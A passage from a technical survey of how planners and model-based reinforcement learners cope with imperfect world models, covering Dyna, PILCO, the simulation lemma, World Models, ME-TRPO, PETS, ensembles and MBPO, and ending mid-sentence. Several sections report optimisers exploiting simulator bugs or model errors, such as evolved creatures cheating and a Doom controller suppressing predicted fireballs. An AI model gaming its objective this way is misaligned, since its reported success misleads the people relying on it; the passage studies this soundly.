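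Counting interpretations exactly can take a lot of computation, so DeFAULT can instead count the minimal sets of features that cause a failure, which Robertson calls diagnoses. In the example, each plan has one diagnosis, {a} for the first and {b, c} for the second. Counting diagnoses alone would rate the plans equal, so DeFAULT also uses the size of each diagnosis, since a smaller one covers more interpretations.

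Robertson compared DeFAULT with a planner that ignored the uncertain features and used FF's plan-length estimate. The test problems included modified competition domains, such as the printer domain. DeFAULT ran at a similar speed to the other planner and found plans that failed in fewer interpretations. Counting diagnoses scaled better than counting interpretations.

These results apply only to gaps that someone has marked. The pipeline modellers had not listed "the pipe must touch the tank" as a possible constraint, because they didn't know they had left it out. Given their model, DeFAULT would have no assumption to record for the move from A3 into S12, so it would count the false plan as certain to succeed.

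## Learned models in control, 1990 to 2017: the error is noticed and measured

Robertson's planner could allow only for gaps that someone had marked by hand. A program that learns its model from data can find some of the model's weak spots itself, because it can count how often it has tried each action. Early systems mostly ignored these counts, fitting a model to their data and then planning as if the model were correct.

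### Dyna

Richard Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990) tested a design called Dyna, which combines trial and error with planning. After each real step, a Dyna program stores the outcome in its world model and adjusts its estimates of how good its actions are. It then takes k hypothetical steps. For each one, it picks a state and an action, gets the outcome from the model, and adjusts the same estimates as if the step had really happened.

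Sutton tested the program in a maze of 6 by 9 squares with a reward at the goal. Without planning, it learned only the last step before the goal on its first trip, and about one more step on each later trip. With k = 100, the hypothetical steps spread the value of the goal backward through the maze, and the program was generally following the shortest path by its fourth trip.

Dyna updates its estimates the same way from real and hypothetical outcomes, so an error in the model affects them just as a fact would. Sutton produced such errors by changing the maze after the program had learned it. In one experiment, he blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The model still showed the short path as open, which is a permissive error. Two versions of Dyna used Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in each state, and found the longer path after about 800 steps.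 A third version, which stored a policy and a value for each state, received almost no reward in the remaining 2,000 steps. Running into the wall gave it the data to correct its model, but its policy did not recover.

In the other experiment, Sutton opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the long path open. The model now had a restrictive error, and only one of the three versions found the shortcut. That version added a bonus of ε√n to the reward for any action it had not tried for n steps, where ε is a small constant. Before the shortcut opened, it earned slightly less because the bonus made it keep retesting old actions.

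### Treating the model as true

Certainty equivalence means planning with a fitted model as if it were true. Jeff Schneider, in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1996), contrasted it with an older idea from control theory, which divides a decision into three parts. The deterministic part is whatever would be best if the model were perfect. Caution means allowing for the model's possible errors, and probing means accepting a worse result now to get better data. Sutton's bonus is a form of probing, which does little harm when a mistake means bumping into a wall. Schneider was thinking of production lines, where a failed experiment reduces output and the existing data cover only a narrow range of careful operation.

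Schneider's test was a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top. The program had to push the cart to a target 17 units away as fast as possible without dropping the pole. He began with a simple linear controller, which could reach the target from 10 units away but crashed from further out. He used it to collect 50 data points near the target, fitted a more flexible model to them, and computed the best policy in that model. The new policy worked from 12 units away but also crashed from further out. The best path in the model went through pole angles and speeds far from any in the data.

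Dropping the pole carried a penalty of one million, so the model had presumably predicted that the path was safe. The data came from a nearly upright pole and covered the fastest manoeuvres least.

Schneider's remedy used the same 50 points. His regression method gave a probability distribution for the next state, which was wide where data were scarce, and the cautious planner averaged the cost over this distribution. With a penalty of a million, even a 1 per cent chance of dropping the pole adds 10,000 to the expected cost, so the planner kept to states it knew. On the first run the pole never leaned more than 0.13 radians, or about 7 degrees. Each run added data, and the next policy was faster:

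| Controller | Data points | Cost from 17 units |
|---|---|---|
| linear | 20 | failure |
| model treated as true | 50 | failure |
| cautious, first run | 50 | 12,393 |
| cautious, second run | 221 | 7,114 |
| cautious, third run | 272 | 6,270 |

This is one series of runs on one simulated task, but the two planners that used 50 points differed only in how they handled uncertainty.

Schneider pointed out that his method treated the model's errors at successive steps as independent, although a smooth model that is wrong at one step is usually wrong in the same direction at the next. The method therefore understated the risk of long plans. Over 100 steps, independent errors of 1 mm partly cancel and typically add up to about 10 mm, while errors that are all in the same direction add up to 100 mm.

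One way to avoid this is to draw many complete models, each consistent with the data, run the same controller in every one, and average the returns. Each model's error then persists through the whole run, so a controller that relies on a peculiarity of one model scores well there and poorly in the others. Bagnell and Schneider (2001), in *Autonomous Helicopter Control using Reinforcement Learning Policy Search Methods*, cite earlier work in which maximising mean reward over model uncertainty gave safer and more robust controllers. They flew a real helicopter with a controller learned this way and found it robust. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) credit them with sustained autonomous hover.

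Averaging over models does not remove an error that every plausible model shares. It can also favor a controller that rarely fails but fails disastrously. A controller that scores 100 in nine models and crashes in the tenth, scoring 0, averages 90, so it ranks above one that safely scores 80 in all ten.

### The reality gap

The same problem arose in simulators, which are world models that engineers write by hand, usually from physics. In the 1990s, some researchers used artificial evolution to search for robot controllers in simulators. The program scores a population of controllers, breeds new ones from the best with random changes, and repeats.

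In 1994, Karl Sims evolved both the bodies and the control networks of simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. Some of them exploited a bug in how the simulator handled momentum and moved by hitting themselves with their own paddles. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims offers a video of outtakes in which "unexpected methods of cheating were discovered". The cheating was mostly amusing because the creatures never had to work outside the simulator.

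Robots have to work outside the simulator, and roboticists call the difference between simulated and real performance the reality gap. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey measured how this gap depends on random noise in the simulator. They modelled the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across, from measurements of its motors and sensors. Then they evolved neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp, at three noise levels: none, the level measured on the real robot, and double that level. They did five evolutionary runs of 1,000 evaluations for each combination of task and noise level.

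The researchers loaded the resulting networks onto the real robot and scored, out of 10, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. They also scored the quality of the behaviour. The averages were:

| Noise in the simulator | Match, obstacles | Match, lamp | Quality, obstacles | Quality, lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| as measured | 8.0 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| double | 6.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

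The scores are subjective, and the people who gave them had built the simulator. With five runs per cell, small differences mean little. The individual cases are more informative because they show how the controllers failed.

One network evolved without noise always turned the simulated robot by exactly ninety degrees, so the robot went round the arena indefinitely and scored highly. The real robot never turns by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off the circuit and hit things, because the network ignored the sensors on one side. Adding noise to the simulator removes this kind of exploit, since a controller that needs identical turns scores badly once the turns vary.

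A network evolved with double noise failed for the opposite reason. It used one light sensor on each side of the robot to drive the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received slightly too little light to drive the wheels. In the simulator, random noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold, which drove the robot forward. The real sensors were less noisy, so the robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall. Extra noise in a simulator is therefore not always a safety margin, because a search can find controllers that depend on noise the real world lacks. Jakobi and colleagues considered their evidence inconclusive on whether noise can compensate for a simulator's other deficiencies.

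### PILCO

Schneider's planner and the helicopter controller both tracked how uncertain their models were. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, built a general method around this. They use the term "model bias" for the problem that arises when a planner relies too heavily on a learned model, and regard it as one of the key difficulties of learning with models.

PILCO's dynamics model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown function from nearby data points. For each state and action it gives a mean prediction and a variance, which grows with distance from the data. PILCO then proceeds as follows:

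1. Fit the Gaussian process to all the transitions recorded so far.
2. Start a rollout from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over states. Predict the distribution of the next state, including the model's own uncertainty, approximate it by another Gaussian, and continue from there.
3. Add up the expected cost along the rollout, calculate how it changes with each parameter of the policy, and adjust the parameters to lower it.
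4. When the policy stops improving in the model, run it on the real system, record the new data and return to the first step.

Suppose a policy gets a reward only if the tip of a pole ends within 5 cm of a target. For two policies, the mean prediction is exactly on target, but the standard deviation is 1 cm for one and 20 cm for the other. A planner that uses only the means rates them equally. A planner that also uses the variances gives the first policy an almost 100 per cent chance of success and the second about 20 per cent, so it avoids the policy with the more uncertain prediction.

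On a physical cart-pole, PILCO learned to swing the pole up from a hanging position and balance it, using only 17.5 seconds of interaction spread over a few trials.

PILCO does not fully solve correlated errors, because it treats the model's uncertainty as independent noise at every step. Its variances also depend on assumptions about how smoothly the system behaves. If the true dynamics change abruptly between two data points, such as when the cart hits the end of its track, the Gaussian process can make a wrong prediction with low variance. According to *When to Trust Your Model*, Gaussian processes perform excellently when data are scarce. For larger problems, researchers later turned to ensembles of neural networks.

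### From one-step error to lost return

How much can a small error in a model cost? Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh gave a general answer in 2002, which became known as the simulation lemma. In a common form, it assumes that rewards lie between 0 and Rmax and that the model has the right reward function. Let δ be the largest error in the model's one-step probabilities: for any state, any action and any set of next states, the model's probability of landing in that set is within δ of the true one. Then for every policy π,

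|J_model(π) − J_world(π)| ≤ γ δ Rmax / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, which appears because the model can be wrong at every step. The other comes from Rmax/(1 − γ), the highest possible return from any state, because one wrong prediction can throw off the estimate of all later rewards. The leading γ appears because a wrong next state can affect rewards only from the next step on.

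With Rmax = 1, δ = 0.01 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the bound is 0.9 and the highest possible return is 10. If γ rises to 0.99, the bound is 99 and the highest possible return is 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing. The bound grows more than a hundredfold when the effective horizon grows tenfold. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a tighter version of the lemma, which Lobel and Parr proved in 2024, to derive a horizon within which planning is safe up to a chosen tolerance.

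The lemma limits the error in predicting one policy. To find the cost of choosing a policy with the model, one needs another step, which Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, include in their proofs. The lost return is exactly

(how much the model underrates the best policy) + (how much it overrates the chosen policy) − (the chosen policy's predicted advantage)

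In the ford example, the model predicted the road's return correctly but overestimated the ford's by 4.95, so it predicted that the ford would return 1.26 more than the road. The loss was 0 + 4.95 − 1.26 = 3.69. Since the planner always chooses the policy with the higher predicted return, the last term never adds to the loss, so the loss is at most twice the largest prediction error.

These bounds are hard to apply to a real robot, because δ is the worst error over all states and actions, including those nobody has tried. It can be large even when the average error on recorded data is low. The lemma also does not account for how close a wrong prediction is to the truth. If a model predicts with complete certainty that the cart will end up 1 mm from its true position, it gives the true position a probability of zero, so δ is 1, just as it would be for a much larger error.

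For such systems, a more useful question is whether small errors grow. Suppose a dynamics model adds 1 mm of error at each step. If the system doubles any deviation from one step to the next, the error is 1 mm after one step, 3 mm after two and 1,023 mm after ten. Researchers call this growth compounding error. If the system instead halves deviations, as a stable controller might, the total never reaches 2 mm.

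Part of the trouble is that the model has to make predictions from its own output. It learned from real states, but after one imperfect prediction it may be working from a state that never occurs, where its next prediction can be much worse. Two kinds of remedy emerged by 2017:

- In 2012 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proposed collecting training data with the policies that the planner produces, as well as from ordinary exploration, so that the model improves where the planner takes it. Schneider's repeated runs had followed the same pattern.
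- Other researchers trained the model on states from its own rollouts and taught it to predict the real next state from them. This makes it better at correcting its own mistakes.

Both help with mistakes that come up during training, but neither ensures that the next search will stay where the model is accurate. In visual foresight, developed from 2017, a robot plans with a neural network that predicts video of what its arm will do. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) report in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the planner could exploit inaccuracies in the model and the reward function, which made the robot's performance inconsistent.

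### Planning less far ahead

If errors matter more over long horizons, a planner with a poor model might do better by looking less far ahead. Jiang and colleagues tested this by separating two discount factors that are normally the same. The evaluation factor, fixed at 0.99, defines how good a policy is. The planner uses the guidance factor γ inside its model, and they varied it from 0 to 0.99.

They generated 1,000 random decision problems with 10 states and 2 actions each. Every action led to one of five randomly chosen states, with random probabilities, and average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. For each problem they simulated 1,000 datasets each of 5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories, with 10 random actions per trajectory. Five trajectories give 50 transitions for 20 combinations of state and action, or 2.5 observations per combination on average. They then estimated a model from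 each dataset by counting, found the exact best policy in it for each γ, and measured that policy's value in the true problem.

With scarce data, the true loss fell as γ rose from 0, reached a minimum and then rose again. Averaged over all problems, the best γ lay between about 0.4 and 0.65, which corresponds to an effective horizon of two or three steps instead of the true hundred. The best γ increased with the amount of data, both on average and for almost every individual problem.

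In a related set of runs, they recorded each policy's value in the estimated model, calculated with the true discount factor of 0.99. This value kept rising as γ increased to 0.99, but the policies' true value began to fall at a lower γ. The longer planning horizon was making the plans fit noise in the data.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. If the rewards are known and γ is 0, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, and errors in the transition probabilities can't change its choice. As γ rises, different transition models make different policies optimal. They prove that the set of policies that could be optimal never shrinks as γ grows, and that when γ is near 1 the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For problems of the size they used, that is at least 256 of the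 1,024 possible policies. With more candidates, one is more likely to look good by luck, as with the ten routes in the earlier example.

They also prove a bound on the loss with two parts, for n observations of every state and action. With probability at least 1 − p, the loss is at most

(γ_eval − γ) Rmax / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2Rmax / (1 − γ)²) √( log(2|S||A||Π| / p) / 2n )

where |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at that γ. The left-hand part is the cost of ignoring distant rewards, and it disappears when γ equals the evaluation factor. The right-hand part is the cost of the model's errors, which shrinks with more data but grows with γ. Together they explain why an intermediate value can be best. They don't predict the size of the loss: with an evaluation factor of 0.99 and γ = 0.5, the left-hand part alone is 98 Rmax, out of a highest possible return of 100 Rmax.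 In the single problem that the paper plots in detail, actual losses were no more than about 5.

Another experiment used UCT, a planner that samples possible futures from the current state. The simulator was accurate, and the errors came from taking too few samples. In RockSample, a standard test problem, an intermediate search depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of sampled futures rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. More samples helped here because they made the planner's estimates more accurate.

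In practice nobody knows the true problem, so the best γ has to be estimated from the data. Jiang and colleagues split each dataset into three parts, planned with a model built from two of them and checked the policy in a model built from the third. Choosing γ this way gave losses close to those of the best fixed value at every dataset size. The check works because the parts contain different chance errors. It would not expose an error that all three share, such as one caused by a faulty sensor.

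A shorter horizon must also cover enough of the task. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, study accurate models and find that the loss from planning less far ahead depends on the structure of the rewards and transitions. In the random problems of 2015, rewards were available in every state, so a planner could learn a good deal from the next two or three steps. It would learn less from those steps in a delivery task, where the reward comes only at the end.

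In the ford example, a shorter horizon can even cause the planner to exploit the model's error. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.99 instead of 0.9, and the model still overestimates the chance of a successful crossing at 95 per cent. With the true factor, the model predicts a return of 9.70 for the road and 9.41 for the ford, so the planner takes the road. If the planner uses 0.9 as a precaution, the predictions become 7.29 and 8.55, and it takes the ford. The ford's predicted reward comes two steps sooner, and heavier discounting increases that advantage.

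## Neural world models in 2018: policies that succeed only in the model

PILCO's Gaussian processes become too slow for long recordings of images, so researchers used neural networks to predict video games from their screens. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) went further and trained a game-playing program entirely inside a network's predictions.

### Training inside a predicted game

The game was a scenario from VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player can move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). A program solves the task if it averages more than 750 across 100 games.

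Ha and Schmidhuber's program had three components:

- V, for vision, is a network that compresses each frame into 64 numbers, from which it can roughly rebuild the picture.
- M, for memory, is a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past (its hidden state) from step to step. It uses the 64 numbers, the hidden state and the player's action to predict a probability distribution for the next 64 numbers, and the chance that the player dies.
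- C, the controller, multiplies the 64 numbers and M's hidden state by a set of weights to choose an action. It has only 1,088 weights, while V and M have about six million between them.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random moves and used the recordings to train V, which compresses each frame into 64 numbers, and then M, which predicts the numbers for the next frame. The controller, C, trained only in the game M predicted, never in the real one. After each action, the program drew the next 64 numbers from M's prediction, and it ended the game if the predicted chance of death was above one half. An evolutionary algorithm searched for weights that let C survive as long as possible in this predicted game. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), reports a population of 64 controllers, each of which played 16 games per generation.

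In early experiments, the search found a controller whose movements kept the predicted monsters from firing any fireballs in some games. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it vanish, which they could not do in the real game. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites Ha and Schmidhuber for the term "model exploitation", and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

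Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the model was easy to exploit. It had learned from random play, so a controller that moved differently could reach situations the model had little data on. The controller also received the model's hidden state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. In the predicted game, the hidden state helps determine whether a monster fires, so the search could find movements that changed the hidden state in ways that kept monsters from firing. Monsters in the real game don't depend on that hidden state.

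### Why a noisier model gave better play

M draws each prediction at random from a mixture of five bell curves, which can represent different kinds of outcome, such as a monster firing or holding its fire. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. The usual formula raises the probability of each kind of outcome to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. If a monster has a 10 per cent chance of firing at τ = 1, that falls to about 3 in 10 billion at τ = 0.1 and rises to about 16 per cent at τ = 1.3.

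Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game. The table gives average scores and their spread:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| random moves | – | 210 ± 108 |
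| best entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored almost perfectly in the model but slightly worse than random moves in the real game. At τ = 0.1, the monsters never fired, whatever the player did, because the model almost always sampled the most likely kind of outcome. Any controller would have survived, so evolution did not select for the ability to dodge. The search did not have to find a trick, whereas the fireball-extinguishing policy required it to find particular movements.

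Higher temperatures helped because the monsters fired, so the controller had to learn to dodge, and because random disturbances at every step made it harder for the controller to steer the hidden state. Higher temperatures also made the predicted game more difficult than the real one, with fireballs on less predictable paths and occasional deaths for no visible reason. The controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 therefore did better in the real game than in the model.

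At a temperature of 1.30, the predicted game was so difficult that the controller learned less, although its scores in the real game varied less from game to game. Too much noise had caused a different problem in Jakobi's earlier robot experiments, where it let a controller rely on disturbances that the real robot lacked.

The scores in the model fall steadily as the temperature rises, so Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by testing the controllers in the real game. Each real score is the average of 100 games played by a trained controller, so it doesn't show how much the result would change if they repeated the training.

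A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, asked whether adding Gaussian noise to a deterministic network would work as well as the mixture. The published version argues that a mixture suits all-or-nothing events such as a monster firing. The table doesn't compare the two approaches, because all five controllers trained with the mixture.

### ME-TRPO: several networks and a stopping rule

Noise makes exploiting a model's errors less reliable but doesn't show where the model is wrong. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) looked for signs of these errors in the differences between several networks trained on the same data. Like PILCO, their method, ME-TRPO, alternates between collecting data in the real environment (a physics simulator in their tests) and improving the policy inside the networks.

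When Kurutach and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated swimmer using a single network as the world model, the predicted return was rising at the end of each round of policy improvement while the real return was falling. They tested the network on data held back from training, the usual protection against overfitting, but point out that those data come from the same states as the training data. The policy search moves towards states where data are scarce and the network's errors raise the predicted return. Testing the policy from new starting states doesn't solve the problem if the same network predicts the outcome, because the network tends to repeat its mistakes.

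ME-TRPO uses its ensemble, or group of networks, in two ways:

1. At every simulated step, it picks one network at random to predict the next state. With five networks, a trick that works in only one of them is available at one step in five on average.
2. After every five policy updates, it tests the policy in each network separately. Training continues while the predicted return has improved in more than 70 per cent of them, which means at least four out of five. If the policy keeps failing this test for 25 updates, the program stops and collects new data.

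On six simulated robots, ME-TRPO matched methods that learn without a world model, using about a hundredth of the data. Ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 networks all did better than a single network. The gain was larger for the two-legged half-cheetah and the four-legged ant, whose movements are harder to predict.

The way the program combined the networks affected overfitting. Using the mean or median of their predictions didn't prevent it, and the half-cheetah's performance declined in later rounds. Keeping one network for a whole simulated run, as Bagnell and Schneider had done for their helicopter, also allowed the policy to exploit that network's errors. Switching networks at every step gives a poorer estimate of how a persistent error adds up, but it disrupts strategies that depend on a single network's errors.

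Kurutach and colleagues also tried stopping each round according to the policy's real return, which is not normally available. This did not give the best results, which they attribute to the rule being too cautious and allowing too little exploration to learn a good model. A policy that exploits an error a little can therefore be useful, because the next batch of data comes from where the model is wrong. That is acceptable in a simulator, but collecting the same data on a physical robot could break its leg.

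### PETS: noise in the world and lack of data

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is noise in the world, which causes aleatoric uncertainty. If a truck has tried a river crossing 1,000 times and got through 400 times, its chance of success is close to 40 per cent, but nobody can tell whether the next attempt will succeed, and more data will not change that. The second is lack of data, which causes epistemic uncertainty. If the truck has tried the crossing only twice and got through both times, the true chance could be almost anything, and this uncertainty shrinks as the truck makes more attempts.

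In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) built a planner called PETS that represents both noise in the environment and uncertainty from limited data. To capture noise, each of its networks predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The predicted variance is unreliable far from the training data, where they saw it occasionally collapse to zero or grow towards infinity, so they kept it within the range seen in training.

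PETS trains five such networks on different bootstrap samples to capture the uncertainty caused by lack of data. Each sample consists of N random draws, with replacement, from the N recorded transitions, so some transitions appear several times and about 37 per cent do not appear. The networks' predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce.

PETS plans by trajectory sampling:

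1. Propose a large number of action sequences.
2. For each sequence, start 20 copies of the current state, called particles. Move each one forward by drawing its next state from the distribution that one of the five networks predicts.
3. Average the total reward over the particles, then propose new sequences similar to the best ones. Repeat this a few times.
4. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence, observe the real state, and plan again from there.

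In one variant, each particle keeps the same network for the whole rollout, so the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated. Suppose two particles from one network end at positions 4 and 6, and two from another end at 9 and 11. The variance within each network is 1, which is its estimate of the noise. The networks' averages are 5 and 10, and the variance between them is 6.25, which reflects lack of data. The two variances add up to the total variance of 7.25.

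The PETS planner doesn't use this separation, because it ranks plans only by average reward. If four networks predict a return of 5 for a plan and the fifth predicts 30, the average is 10, and the plan beats one for which all five predict 9. Uncertainty lowers a plan's score only if the particles spread into states with lower rewards.

On the half-cheetah, PETS needed 8 times less data than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times less than Proximal Policy Optimization, two leading methods without a world model. Chua and colleagues also compared four types of model:

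| Model | Represents noise | Represents lack of data | Rank by performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| five networks with variances | yes | yes | 1 |
| one network with variances | yes | no | 2 |
| several networks without variances | no | yes | 3 |
| one network without variances | no | no | 4 |

The ensemble helped, but a single network that predicted variances did better than an ensemble that did not. The benefit of PETS therefore did not come only from disagreement between networks.

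Long planning horizons hurt PETS less than they hurt a planner with a deterministic network, which performed poorly when the horizon was too long. As the particles spread out, expected rewards far in the future depend less and less on the chosen actions, so those rewards have little effect on which plan the planner picks. Jiang and colleagues had shortened the horizon by hand to get a similar benefit.

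### What replanning can repair

Planning again after every action keeps errors from building up over the whole task, because each new plan starts from a real state. It would work for the delivery truck whose `drive` action lacks a delete effect. The first plan is to drive to A, load the package and unload it at D. After the first drive, the planner observes that the truck is at A and no longer at D, so its next plan has to include a drive back. The truck then delivers the package in four steps, even though the model is still wrong.

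Replanning does not help if the first action does the damage. A truck that enters the river because of an optimistic prediction may be stuck by the time the planner observes the result. Replanning also does not help the truck that carries an unsealed drum of solvent, because the planner never observes the spill.

Replanning after each action can also give the search more opportunities to exploit the model. Planners often start from the previous plan and improve it, so each search continues where the last one stopped. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, found that this made exploitation worse.

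### A stronger search

Boney and colleagues compare planning to an adversarial attack, in which someone alters a neural network's input until the network gives a desired output. In planning, the input is the sequence of actions and the desired output is a high predicted return.

One of their experiments used a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. The planner had to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour while keeping the pressure below 3,000 kilopascals. They trained a network on about half a million recorded steps, then adjusted a 300-step plan 10,000 times using Adam, an optimiser that calculates how a small change to each action would affect the result. The plan moved the valves abruptly, and when they ran it in the simulator, the outcome differed from the prediction and the pressure exceeded the limit. This happened even though the system was small and the data plentiful.

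Their remedy was a denoising autoencoder, a second network that learns to remove random noise from recorded states and actions. It changes familiar sequences little and unfamiliar ones a lot, so the planner can subtract the size of the change from a plan's score. With this penalty, the Adam optimizer found a plan that reached the reactor's targets in about ten hours, much faster than the control system engineers had designed.

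They then tested the penalty with PETS on the half-cheetah. They trained three PETS models for 300 episodes each and ran every model for five episodes with each optimiser. The cross-entropy method is the sampling search that PETS normally uses:

| Optimiser | Return without penalty | Return with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy method | 10,955 ± 2,865 | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Adam | failed | 12,796 ± 2,716 |

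The improvement for the cross-entropy method is smaller than the spread between episodes, so it is weak evidence. The result for Adam is much clearer, because without the penalty its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. Both optimisers used the same networks, so an ensemble that was adequate for one failed with the other, which searched more efficiently.

A second network could have errors of its own for the search to exploit. Boney and colleagues argue that a denoising autoencoder avoids this because it learns which direction leads toward more familiar data. Their results show that the penalty helped but don't test that explanation. The penalty also discouraged exploration. When they used it throughout training, the half-cheetah learned to run within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten, and it never reached the level PETS reached after 300.

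### When the networks share an error

Ensembles remain a standard remedy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends them as a practical response to model errors and defines the disagreement of M networks as

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

where f_m is the prediction of network m and μ is the average prediction. Any error that all the networks share cancels in the subtraction. If three networks predict 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 and the true value is 4, the disagreement is less than 0.01 although the average is wrong by 6.

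Networks in an ensemble can easily share an error. The ME-TRPO networks learn from the same data and differ only in their initial weights and the order of the training examples. PETS draws all its bootstrap samples from a single record. If the recorded cart never reached the end of its track, no sample contains a collision, and all five networks may predict that the cart will keep rolling.

Three studies from 2026 tested disagreement between predictors in newer models that, like Ha and Schmidhuber's, predict compressed images. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained five predictors for models of the type used in Dreamer, a widely used reinforcement learning method. They had the models predict 50 steps ahead in four simulated control tasks, then ran the same actions in the simulator. From unfamiliar starting states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell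 to its normal level, while the error in predicted body positions kept growing. The predicted rewards were also too high on average.

Berger and colleagues explain that the model drifts towards familiar compressed states, even when the real system does not go there. All five predictors have learned these states well, so their predictions agree. A PETS-style ensemble that used measured positions and speeds behaved better. When its predictions went wrong, they became unstable and disagreement stayed high. This comparison is based on selected rollouts in one task.

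*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well disagreement among five predictors ranked predictions by their error, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. The score was 0.678 on data from policies that were performing the task, but only 0.027 on data from random actions. Disagreement may therefore give little warning of errors when a search leaves familiar behaviour.

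In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) changed the simulated environment, in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block. Their three predictors shared one image encoder. When the floor was made slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its previous level, while disagreement among the predictors fell to 0.77 times. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2 per cent of runs, compared with 5 per cent when nothing had changed. The largest rise in disagreement, to 1.13 times, came from a change in lighting that did not affect the physics.

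The predictors received three successive frames but made almost no use of the block's motion between them, which would reveal a slippery floor. Removing that motion from the input barely changed their error. Khan and Šiljak therefore don't expect a more varied ensemble to help, because none of its members would have the information needed to disagree. They tested only one task, with three briefly trained predictors and no planner searching for errors. They don't claim that ensembles fail in models like PETS, which use measured states.

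The difference between the predicted and observed next frame, measured in the encoder's compressed form, did roughly double on the slippery floor. A planner can use this increase to detect that its model is wrong, but only after the robot has acted.

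## Short rollouts and pessimism, 2019 to 2024, and a dispute about the cause

The networks in an ensemble can share an error, so their disagreement does not reliably show where a model is wrong. Another precaution is to use the model for only a few steps at a time, starting every rollout from a state that really occurred. Michael Janner and colleagues built model-based policy optimization (MBPO) on this idea in their 2019 paper *When to Trust Your Model*.

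### Short rollouts from real states

MBPO improves its policy with Soft Actor-Critic. This algorithm trains a second network, the critic, to estimate Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For each transition in its data, from state s to state s′ with reward r, it moves the critic's estimate towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the policy takes in s′. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the target contains the critic's own estimate for the next state. The critic allows MBPO to learn tasks that last 1,000 steps from rollouts of only a few steps. The method works as follows:

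1. Train an ensemble of networks on all the real transitions recorded so far, to predict the next state and the reward.
2. Take a step in the real environment and record it.
3. Pick many recorded states at random. From each one, run the current policy in the model for k steps, with a randomly chosen network for every step, and store the predicted transitions.
4. Update the policy and the critic on the predicted transitions, 20 to 40 times for each real step. Then go back to step 2, and retrain the networks at intervals.

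Sutton's Dyna corresponds to k = 1. Janner and colleagues derived a bound that shows what the best k depends on. Let επ be the largest difference in action probabilities between the new policy and the one that collected the data, and let ε be the model's one-step error under the new policy. Both are measured like δ in the simulation lemma. The real return is then at least the return estimated from the branched rollouts minus

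2Rmax ( γᵏ επ / (1 − γ)² + k ε / (1 − γ) )

The first term here is the sum of two terms in the paper's bound. It is the loss from starting at states that the old policy visited, and it shrinks as the rollouts get longer. The second term is the loss from the model's errors. Adding a step after k steps improves the bound if γᵏ επ is greater than ε. With γ = 0.99, επ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the best rollout length is 69 steps. If ε is greater than επ, the best length is zero.

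In practice, an algorithm can measure the model's error only on data from the old policy. The first version of the bound therefore added 2επ to that error to allow for the change of policy. That sum always exceeds επ, so the guarantee was best with no model. The case for using a model came from measurements showing that models trained on more data had errors that grew more slowly as the policy changed.

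On the simulated four-legged ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as Soft Actor-Critic alone did after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the team compared rollout lengths:
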